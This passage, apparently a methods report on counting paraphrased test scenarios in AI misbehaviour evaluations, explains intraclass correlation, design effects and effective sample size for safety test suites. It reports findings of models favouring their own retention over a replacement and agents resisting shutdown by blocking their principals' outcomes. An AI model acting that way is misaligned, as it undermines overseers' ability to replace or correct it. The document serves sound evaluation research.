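# Are paraphrased test scenarios independent? What prompt-sensitivity studies imply for counting test cases

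## Scenarios, variants and what a test count stands for

Developers and outside researchers test language models for misbehaviour by describing a situation to a model and recording what it does. For instance, a model working as an office assistant might read an email saying that a newer system will replace it next week. The tester then checks whether it carries on with its work or misbehaves, such as by hiding the email or copying itself to another machine. Because good situations take time to write and rewording them takes almost none, testers often write or generate a few, have a language model rephrase each one many times, give every version to the model under test, and report how often it misbehaved across the whole set. Readers tend to treat the number of prompts as a measure of the evidence behind that figure. This is right only if fifty rewordings of one situation provide about as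 much evidence as fifty separate situations.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models on a single decision, whether a newer model should replace the one in service. They gave each model the same performance figures twice, once telling it that it was the system in service and once that it was the candidate, and counted how often it favoured itself both times. A program assembled the prompts from 23 system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), 29 user messages and 55 ways of asking for the decision, and also varied the figures and the line of business. This gave 1,000 "unique scenarios" and one rate per model, from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, released a tool that automates this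 kind of testing by having language models invent the scenarios, play them out and score the transcripts. With the tool's diversity setting at 0.2, a suite of 50 evaluations consists of ten distinct scenarios and four perturbed versions of each, and the headline figure is the share of all 50 that score 7 out of 10 or more for the behaviour being tested.

A *scenario* is one test situation, apart from its wording. A *variant* is one wording, format or ordering of a scenario. A *run* is one response by the model to one variant. Models usually choose their words partly by chance, so runs of the same variant can differ, and *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that experimenters who take a single run per prompt may mistake this chance variation for an effect of the wording. A *template* is wording or a layout that many scenarios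 can share, such as a stock opening about the assistant's job. The *misbehaviour rate* is the share of runs, over a stated population of prompts, in which the model does what the tester is looking for.

Published papers use these terms more loosely. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents resist their own shutdown or replacement, expanded 46 base scenarios to 142 by adding eight "variants" to each of twelve. Each variant lowers one pressure on the agent, for example by threatening it with restriction instead of deletion. That change cut the share of episodes in which the agent blocked the outcome its principal needed from 24% to 12%. By the definitions above, these variants are new, closely related scenarios. So are many of the "paraphrases" in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), where GPT-4o rewrote moral dilemmas to shift which values they emphasise.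 *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) started from seven hand-written scenarios in each of 16 risk categories and used a language model to expand them into a suite of 1,072, but the additions have their own settings, tasks and tools. A large suite that grew from a few seeds may thus contain rewordings, new situations or both, and readers cannot tell which from the total alone.

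### Independence and standard error

Two outcomes are *independent* when learning one does not change the odds of the other. For example, after a fair coin lands heads, the odds on the next toss are still even.

The *standard error* of a rate is roughly how far a sample's rate typically lands from the true rate by chance. For n independent coin tosses with probability p of heads, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n). For a fair coin, that is 11 percentage points with 20 tosses and 1.6 with 1,000. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 20 times and writes each result down 50 times, making 1,000 lines. Using n = 1,000 in the formula gives 1.6 points, but the correct figure is still 11, because 49 of every 50 lines are repeats.

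The precision of a test suite's result depends on how independent its variants are. Suppose a suite has 20 scenarios about an agent facing replacement. A language model writes 50 paraphrases of each, which makes 1,000 prompts, and the tester runs each prompt once. The model being tested misbehaves in 100 runs, a rate of 10%. If the prompts count as 1,000 independent tests, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval (1.96 standard errors on either side) runs from about 8% to 12%. If they count as only 20, the standard error is 6.7 points and the interval runs from zero to about 23%. Only the narrower interval would let the tester distinguish this model from one that misbehaves 15% of the time.

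### Two simple readings

The argument for counting 1,000 tests is that models react to wording even where the meaning stays the same. If rewording can change the outcome, the argument goes, then one variant's outcome does not determine the next one's, so each variant is a new test.

The first premise has plenty of support. In *Can We Count on LLMs?*, Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) asked GPT-4, now an old model, to count how often a word appeared in a list, using two wordings of the question that any person would treat as equivalent. On lists of 20 items, it was right 48.2% of the time with one wording and 76.2% with the other. They ran 500 trials of each wording, so chance could not explain the gap. Similar reasoning to this argument also appears in work on model behaviour. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), in discussing the diversity of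 its more than 410,000 generated scenarios, notes that within a subset of 300,000, even the most similar pairs of queries drew different behaviour from models.

The argument for counting 20 tests is that all 50 variants of a scenario mean the same thing, and a model responds to what a prompt means. The model would therefore do the same thing in all 50, so the other 49 add nothing and each scenario counts as one test.

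There is also some evidence that paraphrasing has little effect on average results. In *ManagerBench* (2025), which tests whether models put an operational goal ahead of safety, rephrasing the goal moved scores by about 5 points at most. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested 262 prompts, each in its original form and in one paraphrase, and detected no statistically reliable shift in the behaviour under study across four models. But both results concern averages, which can stay the same even when a model's behaviour changes in individual scenarios, as long as changes in opposite directions cancel out.

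The same experiment can support both arguments. *Read and Ignore* (2026) studied agents left to direct themselves in public-service settings. Two small models each kept to the same broad class of behaviour under every rewording of their instructions. But the Llama model produced some work in 30% to 100% of runs, depending on the wording. In an education scenario, the Qwen model stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original prompt, 0% under one rewording and 100% under another.

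Neither argument holds as a general rule, because the second premise of each is faulty. The argument for 1,000 assumes that because one variant's result does not settle another's, it does not change the odds either, and independence requires the latter. If a model has misbehaved in the first thirty variants of a scenario, we would put its chance of misbehaving in the thirty-first above the suite's average of one in ten. The argument for 20 assumes that the model behaves identically in every variant of a scenario, so a single scenario with mixed outcomes refutes it.

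Either count can still be right for a particular model, depending on how its failures are distributed. The 10% in the example could come from *concentrated* failures, where the model misbehaves in all 50 variants of two scenarios and in no variant of the other eighteen. One run from a scenario is then enough to predict the other 49. The 10% could also come from *scattered* failures, where every variant of every scenario has the same one-in-ten chance of failing, and each scenario has about five failures. A failure in one variant is then no help in predicting the others. Most suites presumably lie somewhere between these patterns, so their effective number of cases (the number of independent cases that would give the same precision) lies between the two counts.

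### What the rate is about

How many tests there are also depends on what the tester wants to learn from them. A count may serve any of these questions:

- How often does the model misbehave in this one scenario, whatever the wording?
- How often does it misbehave in these 20 scenarios?
- How often does it misbehave in scenarios of this kind?

For a single scenario, paraphrases are the right sample, because the population is all the ways to word that scenario and each paraphrase is a draw from it. Given the scenario's own failure rate, the outcome of one variant does not change the odds for another. Five failures in 50 variants give a rate of 10% with a standard error of 4.2 points, and adding paraphrases makes this estimate more precise. Migliarini and colleagues generated their 1,000 prompts largely for this reason, so that the result would not depend on particular phrasings. However, one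 model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, wrote all the paraphrases in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, so the sample represents the wordings that model tends to produce and may leave out much of what hurried or careless people would write.

The difference between these 20 scenarios and scenarios of this kind closely parallels a distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3. The publication distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on a fixed set of test questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. Evaluators commonly report one percentage without stating which they mean. The percentage may well be the same for both, but the uncertainty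 differs. A common method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, where n is the number of questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's overview of the publication, this gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. A fixed benchmark always has the same questions, so differences in their difficulty are not a source of chance. When Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 models on three benchmarks, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

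Their questions have right and wrong answers, and a misbehaviour scenario usually does not, but the distinction carries over with scenarios in the place of questions. It gives these standard errors for the 10% in the running example:

| What the rate is about | Failures concentrated in two scenarios | Failures scattered over all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One scenario, whatever the wording | close to 0 | 4.2 points |
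| These 20 scenarios | close to 0 | 0.9 points |
| Scenarios of this kind | 6.7 points | 0.9 points |

When failures are concentrated, fifty paraphrases of each scenario show almost beyond doubt which two of these 20 scenarios make the model fail, but they show almost nothing about how common such scenarios are. Another set of 20 might contain none, or five. With 5,000 paraphrases of each scenario instead of 50, the suite would grow to 100,000 prompts, but the standard error for scenarios of this kind would stay at 6.7 points. Only new scenarios would reduce it. When failures are scattered, it makes no difference whether the next prompt comes from an old scenario or a new one, but a tester cannot assume in advance that they are scattered. Two of the tasks that NIST describes show that real benchmarks differ in how concentrated their failures are. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on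 both, but on word problems about simple tables their results were more consistent between attempts at the same question, and varied more between questions, than on problems about whether an argument is valid.

Psychologists met the same problem long before language models. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) traces its first description to Herbert Clark, who in 1973 called it the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Researchers commit it when they treat the words or sentences in an experiment as the whole language rather than a sample from it. Ball and colleagues retell Clark's thought experiment, in which one experimenter wants to show that people handle nouns better than verbs and another wants to show the reverse, though there is no real difference. Each tests people on their own choice of nouns and verbs. Both may get a statistically significant result, because some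 nouns are easier than some verbs, and some verbs are easier than some nouns. Testing more people won't expose the mistake, since it only makes each experimenter more certain about the words they chose. Similarly, adding paraphrases to a list of 20 scenarios only makes the results more certain for those 20.

Test variants can greatly outnumber the scenarios they come from. In *KinyaMed*, Bayizere (2026) set out to build a system that sorts patients by urgency from messages in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. A program wrapped each hand-written sentence in different greetings, time expressions and closing lines, and could generate a million rows in 130 seconds. One evaluation set had 17,942 rows built from nine sentences. Bayizere treats the 446 rows built from one sentence about fever and a rash as a single observation, and the project's acceptance check, which counts distinct sentences,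 returned no verdict on the set. Counting sentences seems right for judging how well a system would handle patients' messages in general, but the set had ample data for someone who only wanted to know whether greetings upset the system's reading of those nine sentences.

Some researchers who study model behaviour already count in a similar way. For most measurements, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all responses to them as one unit of analysis. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), an image-generation safety test, has 10,709 prompts derived from 1,452 underlying harms. Its main significance test runs on groups of related prompts because rewordings of one harm are not independent.

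Even the number of scenarios supports a claim about a wider kind of situation only if the scenarios represent that kind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, requires test inputs to resemble what the model will meet in use, and lists this separately from sample size. Testers rarely draw scenarios at random. In *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 test environments, some of which were variations on the same underlying scenario. Their first versions typically produced no misbehaviour, so they adjusted the environments until some appeared, and they say they do not know how well the results carry over to more natural settings. They also describe the number of "essentially different environments" as a major bottleneck on the strength of their evidence,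 even with an average of more than 57,000 samples per environment.

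## Correlation within a scenario and the effective number of cases

Suppose the failures behind the 10% misbehaviour rate in the running example are partly concentrated in certain scenarios. In a quarter of scenarios of this kind, the model has a 40% chance of misbehaving on any variant, and in the rest it never misbehaves. A suite of 20 scenarios would contain about five risky ones, each with about 20 failures in its 50 variants.

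If a tester knows that a scenario's failure rate is 40%, each variant has a 40% chance of failing, whatever happened on the others. The variants are *independent given the scenario*. But the tester does not know which scenarios are risky. Before any runs, the tester should put the chance of failure on a given variant at 10%. After one failure in the same scenario, that chance rises to 40%, because only risky scenarios produce failures. The variants are therefore not *independent outright*, and the coin-toss formula for the standard error requires outright independence.

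Repeated coding tests have the same structure. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. Their statistical model gives each problem its own probability of success and treats the runs as independent given that probability. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems, so the result of the first run usually matched the other four.

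### Intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ (rho), is the share of the total variance in outcomes that lies between scenarios. A yes-or-no outcome with rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at a rate of 10%. If pₛ is a scenario's own rate, averaged over all its wordings, then

ρ = Var(pₛ) / p(1 − p)

In the example, a quarter of the scenarios have a rate of 0.4 and the rest have a rate of 0, so the mean is 0.1. The variance of these rates is ¼ × 0.3² + ¾ × 0.1² = 0.03, so ρ is 0.03/(0.1 × 0.9), or one third. ρ is 1 for concentrated failures and 0 for scattered ones.

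We can also define ρ as the correlation between the outcomes of two variants of one scenario. Bottomley, Kirby and colleagues (2016), in *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?*, start from this second definition, for patients in villages and households. They derive the first by assuming that observations are independent given their cluster. For yes-or-no outcomes, once one variant of a scenario has failed, the chance that another fails is p + ρ(1 − p). With p = 0.1 and ρ = 1/3, that is 0.1 + 0.3, the 40% found above.

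### The design effect

Survey statisticians faced this problem because interviewing several people in one village costs less than travelling to several villages, much as paraphrasing a scenario takes less work than writing a new one. According to Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, Leslie Kish coined the term *design effect* in 1965. The design effect is the variance of an estimate under the actual sampling plan, divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give.

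The formula for clustered samples comes from adding up variances and covariances, as Maurice Kendall does in the foreword to Kish, Groves and Krotki's *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (1975). If there are S scenarios with m variants each, and each variant is run once, the total number of runs is N = Sm.

1. Each outcome has variance p(1 − p), so the m outcomes of one scenario contribute m × p(1 − p).
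2. The variance of a sum also includes a covariance for every ordered pair of outcomes. One scenario has m(m − 1) such pairs, each with covariance ρ × p(1 − p). The number of failures in the scenario therefore has variance m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].
3. If the scenarios are independent of one another, which a shared template may prevent, their variances add up. The total number of failures has S times the variance in step 2.
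4. The overall rate is the total number of failures divided by N, so its variance is the total's variance divided by N²:

Var(rate) = p(1 − p)/N × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance for N independent tests, and the bracket is the design effect. Dividing N by the design effect gives the effective number of cases. Kish and colleagues work through a case with 50 people per cluster, the same cluster size as in the running example, and ρ at 0.1. The design effect is then 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so 1,000 prompts amount to 169 effective cases.

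| ρ | Design effect | Effective cases | Standard error of a 10% rate | Limit with unlimited paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 points | none |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 169 | 2.3 points | 200 |
| 0.3 | 15.7 | 64 | 3.8 points | 67 |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 39 | 4.8 points | 40 |
| 0.7 | 35.3 | 28 | 5.6 points | 29 |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 6.7 points | 20 |

With 50 paraphrases per scenario, the formula multiplies ρ by 49, so even a correlation of 0.1 makes the effective number of cases about five sixths smaller than the actual number. Increasing ρ from 0.5 to 1 only reduces the effective number from 39 to 20. A tester therefore needs to know whether ρ is nearer 0 or 0.1 more than whether it is nearer 0.5 or 0.7.

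The formula assumes that every scenario has the same number of variants, but Anglin (2026) notes in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that the average is a reasonable substitute when the numbers differ. Kaur, who applies the formula to safety suites built from templates and families of paraphrases, warns that the effective number is an approximation for variance. The number of failures in a suite with 64 effective cases need not follow the same distribution as the number in 64 independent tests.

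The table also applies only to the rate across all scenarios of this kind. For the rate in these 20 scenarios, the standard error is slightly smaller than the coin-toss formula gives. With ρ at one third, the standard error is 0.8 points for these 20 scenarios and 3.9 points for all scenarios of this kind, while the coin-toss formula gives 0.9. In their coding data, Zhou and colleagues found that intervals that treated every run as independent were about half as wide as they should be for new problems and about twice as wide for the fixed set.

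### The limit on what paraphrases can add

The effective number of cases can also be written as

S / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

As the number of paraphrases m grows, the term (1 − ρ)/m shrinks towards zero and the effective number of cases approaches S/ρ from below. If ρ is 0.3, twenty scenarios give 20 effective cases with one paraphrase each, 45 with five, 54 with ten and 64 with fifty. The limit is 67, so going from fifty paraphrases per scenario to five thousand would add fewer than three effective cases.

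The number of variants needed rises steeply near the limit. To reach n effective cases, a tester needs m = n(1 − ρ)/(S − nρ) variants per scenario. In the same suite, 60 effective cases require 21 variants per scenario, 66 require 231, and no number of variants gives 67. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the single-cluster form of this formula for people's ratings of model responses, where the required number of ratings also becomes infinite once the target reaches 1/ρ.

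Medical researchers have run into the limit when planning trials. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial of breastfeeding support in an English region with 40 midwifery teams, 20 for each arm. To detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50% with 80% power, a trial that assigned women individually would need 385 per arm. A trial that assigns whole teams needs more than 385 × ρ teams per arm to achieve the same power. Estimates of ρ from similar trials ranged from 0.005 to 0.07. At the lower value, two teams per arm are enough, but at the upper value the trial needs 27 and has only 20. Recruiting more mothers from the same teams could not make up the difference, and the smallest rise the trial could detect would be about 12 percentage points. By the same rule, a claim that requires 100 independent cases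 needs more than 30 scenarios when ρ is 0.3.

Adding new scenarios can increase the effective number of cases without this limit. Spreading the same 1,000 prompts over 40 scenarios, with 25 paraphrases each, would give 122 effective cases instead of 64.

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on maintenance of industrial equipment, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation between questions on the same rule (ρ) averaged 0.896 across 30 models, which makes the design effect about 40. Each rule's 45 questions were therefore worth little more than one independent question, and accounting for the correlation raised the margin of error at 75% accuracy from 1.2 points to 7.5. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports a similar loss when models rated the same item ten times. On one dataset, the ten ratings carried as much information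 as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, depending on the model and prompt. Extrapolating to unlimited ratings gave the equivalent of at most 3.13 independent ratings in any of the study's settings.

Correlations this high are unusual in other fields. The foreword to the fertility study gives an expected range of 0 to 0.2, and Bottomley and colleagues cite a survey of primary-care studies in which the median was 0.01. These values are not a safe guess for paraphrased prompts, but the high figures for language models do not apply directly either, because the *DiagnosticIQ* questions differ in more than wording and the ratings are repeats of one task.

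### Wording variance and sampling noise

The remaining share of the variance, 1 − ρ, lies within scenarios and has two sources. Some wordings of a scenario may be more likely than others to bring out the misbehaviour, and the model may also respond differently to exactly the same prompt. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a study of how altered wording affects benchmark scores, separate the two by splitting the total variance into three parts. If q is the chance that a run of one particular variant misbehaves, the split for yes-or-no outcomes is

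p(1 − p) = Var(pₛ) + E[Var(q | scenario)] + E[q(1 − q)]

where E stands for an average. The first part is the variance between scenarios. The second is the *wording variance*: how much q differs among the wordings of one scenario, averaged over scenarios. The third is the *sampling noise*. It is zero for a prompt on which the model always or never misbehaves, and largest for a prompt on which it misbehaves half the time.

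The 40% failure rate in the risky scenarios described earlier could arise in two different ways. If every wording has a 40% chance of failing, the wording variance is zero and the sampling noise is ¼ × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.06. If 40% of the wordings always fail and the rest never do, the wording variance is 0.06 and the sampling noise is zero. In both cases, the variance between scenarios is 0.03 and ρ is one third.

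If the tester runs every variant r times, the variance of the overall rate becomes

(1/S) × [between-scenario variance + wording variance/m + sampling noise/(mr)]

New scenarios reduce all three terms, new paraphrases reduce the last two, and reruns reduce only the last. Similarly, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using models to rate language learners, says that agreement between runs supports conclusions about reliability for only one prompt and one model. It also treats a paraphrase as a different instrument if it changes what the model is rating, for example by adding a criterion. In a misbehaviour suite, paraphrases that change the situation would inflate the wording variance, because differences between scenarios would be counted as differences in wording.

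At temperature 0, models nearly always pick their most probable next word, so rerunning a scenario adds almost no information. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values built on 225 short stories, used this setting and got nearly identical results from run to run. Counting every run as a separate observation would have raised the count from 225 to 6,750 and made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

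Zhou and colleagues report correlations between runs of the same coding problem that ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across models, with a median of 0.74 among the 14 models they pooled. All runs of a problem used the same prompt, so any peculiarity in its wording affected them all in the same way. The correlation between reruns therefore equals the between-scenario share plus the wording share, which makes it at least as high as ρ for paraphrases and possibly much higher. The runs also used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and more random sampling would lower the correlations.

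### Three imagined models

Three imagined models, each with an overall misbehaviour rate of 10%, show how sensitivity to wording can come apart from independence.

- Model A responds to the scenario alone. It misbehaves in every run of every variant in one scenario out of ten, and never in the others.
- Model B misbehaves at random. Every run has a 10% chance of misbehaviour, whatever the scenario or wording.
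- Model C always gives the same outcome for the same exact wording, but one wording in ten triggers misbehaviour, with no pattern across scenarios.

The *flip rate* is the probability that two variants of one scenario get different outcomes. It is zero for model A and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, for models B and C.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance between scenarios (ρ) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
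| Share from wording | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share from sampling noise | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flip rate | 0 | 18% | 18% |
| Effective cases, 1,000 prompts run once | 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Effective cases after running each prompt twice | 20 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Effective cases after adding 1,000 new paraphrases instead | 20 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The same suite provides 20 effective cases for Model A and 1,000 for Model B, although both are completely insensitive to wording. It also provides 1,000 for Model C, which is at the opposite extreme of sensitivity. Prompt sensitivity and independence are therefore different properties, and a tester who finds that wording has no effect cannot conclude that the variants are near-repeats.

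A large wording share does limit ρ, because the three shares add up to 1, so less variance is left for differences between scenarios. If wording accounts for 30% of the variance, ρ is at most 0.7 and the running example has at least 28 effective cases. If wording accounts for half, that minimum rises only to 39. Strong sensitivity to wording therefore rules out a count of 20 but does little to support a count near 1,000.

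Model C's behaviour is deterministic, but its outcomes on different paraphrases are independent because the choice of paraphrases is random. Each new wording of a scenario has a one-in-ten chance of being a trigger, regardless of the outcomes of the other wordings. Running the same wording again gives the same result, so it adds no information. For someone interested only in the 1,000 exact prompts in the suite, one run of each would give model C's exact rate.

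With a single run per prompt, models B and C both produce about 100 failures, spread at random over the 20 scenarios, so no analysis of those results can tell the two models apart. Rerunning the failed prompts can, because about 10 of the 100 would fail again under model B and all 100 under model C. This difference matters to anyone trying to fix the problem, because model C has wordings that trigger the misbehaviour every time, which a developer can study, and model B has none. Telling A from C requires several paraphrases of each scenario rather than reruns, since both models give the same result every time a prompt is rerun.

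Romanou and colleagues ran each altered question once, so they treat their estimate of the wording variance as an upper bound that may include sampling noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which studies benchmarks scored by language models, uses three runs per combination because noise can't be measured from a single run. Two or three runs may be enough. When Zhou and colleagues ran half of their problems two or three times, the correlation they estimated differed from the correlation in the other half by about 0.1 on average, slightly more than the difference of 0.08 with all five runs.

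Real models can combine the three patterns. Kaur describes a test of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, with 328 harmful prompts and five responses to each. Four prompts drew a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal, and about half of the sampled responses to one of those prompts scored that way. That prompt was far riskier than most, as in models A and C, yet its outcome varied from run to run, as in model B.

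## Which measures of prompt sensitivity bear on independence

Few studies of prompt sensitivity report ρ, which a tester may want to know before building a suite. Most report how far a model's overall score moved between formats, how often its answers changed, or an index of their own. Only some of these figures can be converted to ρ.

### Differences in overall score

The gap between a model's scores in two formats is only a lower bound on the flip rate, the share of questions whose outcome changes, because opposite changes cancel out. If a model gets 60% of a benchmark's questions right in one format and 40% in another, at least 20% of the questions must have changed outcome. The flip rate would be 52% if results in the two formats were independent, and 100% if the model got exactly those questions right in the second format that it got wrong in the first.

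Some studies try many formats and report the gap between the best and the worst. Even the lower bound then applies only to those two formats, and a typical pair may differ far less. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), which trains models to answer more consistently, avoids this measure because it is sensitive to outliers.

Changes in individual outcomes often cancel out in the overall score. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) tracked individual test items while optimising prompts for higher scores. In five configurations, the number of items that changed outcome was at least five times the net change. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) tested Llama 3 70B on clinical records and found that prompts with similar accuracy could have very different flip rates.

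In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models reworded factual and mathematical questions. Accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 points. One small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, had the same accuracy on a set of factual questions whether the researchers scored its answer to the original wording or its most common answer across paraphrases. But the two answers received different labels on 23% of the questions.

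That 23% counts any change among the labels "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", so it can include switches from a wrong answer to no answer, which don't affect accuracy. On another set of questions, the same model was right only about 1% of the time but 22% of its labels changed, so nearly all of those changes must have been between wrong answers and no answer. In tests for misbehaviour, the flip rate will likewise be higher if a refusal and harmless compliance count as different outcomes than if both count as "did not misbehave". Only the second way of counting matches a misbehaviour rate.

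### Agreement between variants of one item

The more useful measures compare variants of the same item. *ProSA* (2024) defines PromptSensiScore as the absolute difference in score between two prompt variants of an item, averaged over all pairs of variants and then over all items. If answers are scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong, each difference is 1 when the outcome changes and 0 when it doesn't, so PromptSensiScore is the flip rate. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses it this way, with 12 templates. *ProSA* also applies it to graded scores between 0 and 1, in which case it is an average distance and the conversion to ρ given below does not hold.

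Faghih and colleagues report a similar figure, the probability that two independently drawn paraphrases of a question get different labels. Independent draws can pick the same paraphrase twice, and these self-pairs always have matching labels. With three paraphrases per question, a third of the draws are self-pairs, so the figure is a third lower than the flip rate; with ten, it is a tenth lower. *Flip-Flop Consistency* excludes self-pairs from its agreement formula, so one minus its result is the flip rate.

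Another common figure is the share of items on which at least two variants disagree, which reached 48% in one setting that Faghih and colleagues tested. This share depends heavily on the number of variants. If every variant of every scenario independently has a 10% chance of failing, about 65% of scenarios will show mixed outcomes with ten variants each, and over 99% with fifty. The flip rate is 18% in both cases. The share of items that a model gets right under every wording also depends heavily on the number of variants.

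*POSIX* (2024) builds its index from log-likelihoods, which measure how probable a given response is under each version of the prompt. This makes the index suitable for long free-form answers, but it does not yield ρ, because the size of a shift in probability does not show whether the model started or stopped misbehaving.

### Paraphrastic consistency

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) present the measure that leads most directly to ρ in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* They compare a language model to a child who gets a word problem about 7 + 7 wrong. The child may have misread the problem or be unable to add, and a single wording can't show which. They therefore collected many wordings of each reasoning problem and called each set a *bucket*.

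Let θ be the share of a bucket's paraphrases that the model gets right. *Paraphrastic consistency*, or PC, is the probability that two paraphrases from one bucket are both right or both wrong. For a given bucket, the chance that both are right is θ² and the chance that both are wrong is (1 − θ)². Averaging over buckets gives

PC = E[θ²] + E[(1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)]

The last term is the flip rate. If a model is right on 80% of all paraphrases, PC can range from 0.68 to 1. It is 1 when the model gets every bucket entirely right or entirely wrong, and 1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.68 when it gets four fifths of every bucket right. These extremes correspond to the concentrated and scattered failures of the running example.

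The next step uses the law of total variance, which splits the variance of an outcome into an average within groups and a variance between them. If A is the model's overall accuracy,

A(1 − A) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ)

Srikanth and colleagues call the first term on the right the variance attributable to paraphrasing. Dividing it by the total gives the *proportion of variance attributable to paraphrasing*, or PVAP. The second term is the variance between buckets, and its share of the total is ρ. Therefore ρ = 1 − PVAP, and since the variance within buckets is half the flip rate,

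ρ = 1 − (1 − PC) / [2A(1 − A)]

The same formula works for misbehaviour, with the misbehaviour rate p in place of A. The numerator is the flip rate for two variants of one scenario. The denominator, 2p(1 − p), is the flip rate we would see if the variants were independent. ρ is 0 if variants of one scenario flip as often as independent ones would, and 0.5 if they flip half as often.

Testers can calculate ρ from their own results in the same way. If x of a scenario's m variants fail, x(m − x) of its m(m − 1)/2 pairs disagree. The flip rate, excluding self-pairs, is the average share of disagreeing pairs across scenarios. *Large-scale survey of prion protein genetic variability in scrapie disease-free goats* used an estimator of this kind, named after Fleiss and Cuzick, to measure how similar goats on the same farm were in certain genes. The estimator also handles farms of different sizes,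 or scenarios with different numbers of variants.

### What the data show

Srikanth and colleagues took 250 problems from each of four datasets, 1,000 in all. Some problems asked which of two events better explains a short story, and others asked whether a new fact makes a conclusion more or less likely. Crowdworkers reworded the problems, and one of the researchers checked every rewording, which left 7,782 valid paraphrases, or about eight per problem. Paraphrases could differ slightly in meaning. For example, "The man saved 10% with a coupon" could replace "The man got a discount" because the correct answer to the problem stayed the same. These small changes in content may account for some of the variance within buckets, which would make ρ lower than for strict paraphrases.

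They did not publish ρ for each model, but the formula gives it from their accuracy and consistency figures. These are the results for one of the four datasets:

| Model | Accuracy | PC | ρ | Independent cases in ten paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 52.6% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 1.5 |
| BiLSTM | 60.4% | 74.2% | 0.46 | 1.9 |
| RoBERTa | 84.6% | 90.1% | 0.62 | 1.5 |
| DeBERTa-V3 | 80.5% | 84.1% | 0.49 | 1.8 |
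| GPT-3 Curie | 51.3% | 88.0% | 0.76 | 1.3 |

RoBERTa's outcomes on paraphrases agreed with each other nine percentage points more often than those of the bag-of-words model, which uses only the words and short phrases in the text. However, ρ is the same for both models. RoBERTa was right far more often, so its outcomes would agree more often even by chance.

These values may be somewhat too high, because putting observed bucket accuracies straight into the formula for PC also pairs each paraphrase with itself. With eight paraphrases per bucket, this makes the flip rate about an eighth too low. Correcting for it would lower RoBERTa's ρ from 0.62 to about 0.57.

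The models are also old. GPT-3 Curie, the one most like a current assistant, belongs to a family from 2020, and the others are classifiers trained on the task. The table shows how to do the conversion and that ρ can be high for paraphrases, but it is a poor guide to ρ for a current model. Newer models may well be more consistent, but that would not by itself mean that ρ is higher. When Srikanth and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa on increasing amounts of text, accuracy and PC kept rising, but beyond about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) PVAP stayed roughly constant, and therefore so did ρ, by the formula.

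They also compared human paraphrases with 7,295 machine-written ones. On three of the four datasets, RoBERTa was more consistent on the machine-written versions. The crowdworkers were given the whole problem, while the paraphrasing models were given only the sentence to reword. The human versions differed more from the original in vocabulary and sentence structure. Suites that rely on machine paraphrases may therefore have a higher ρ, and fewer effective cases, than suites of the same size with wordings from many people.

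### Agreement when misbehaviour is rare

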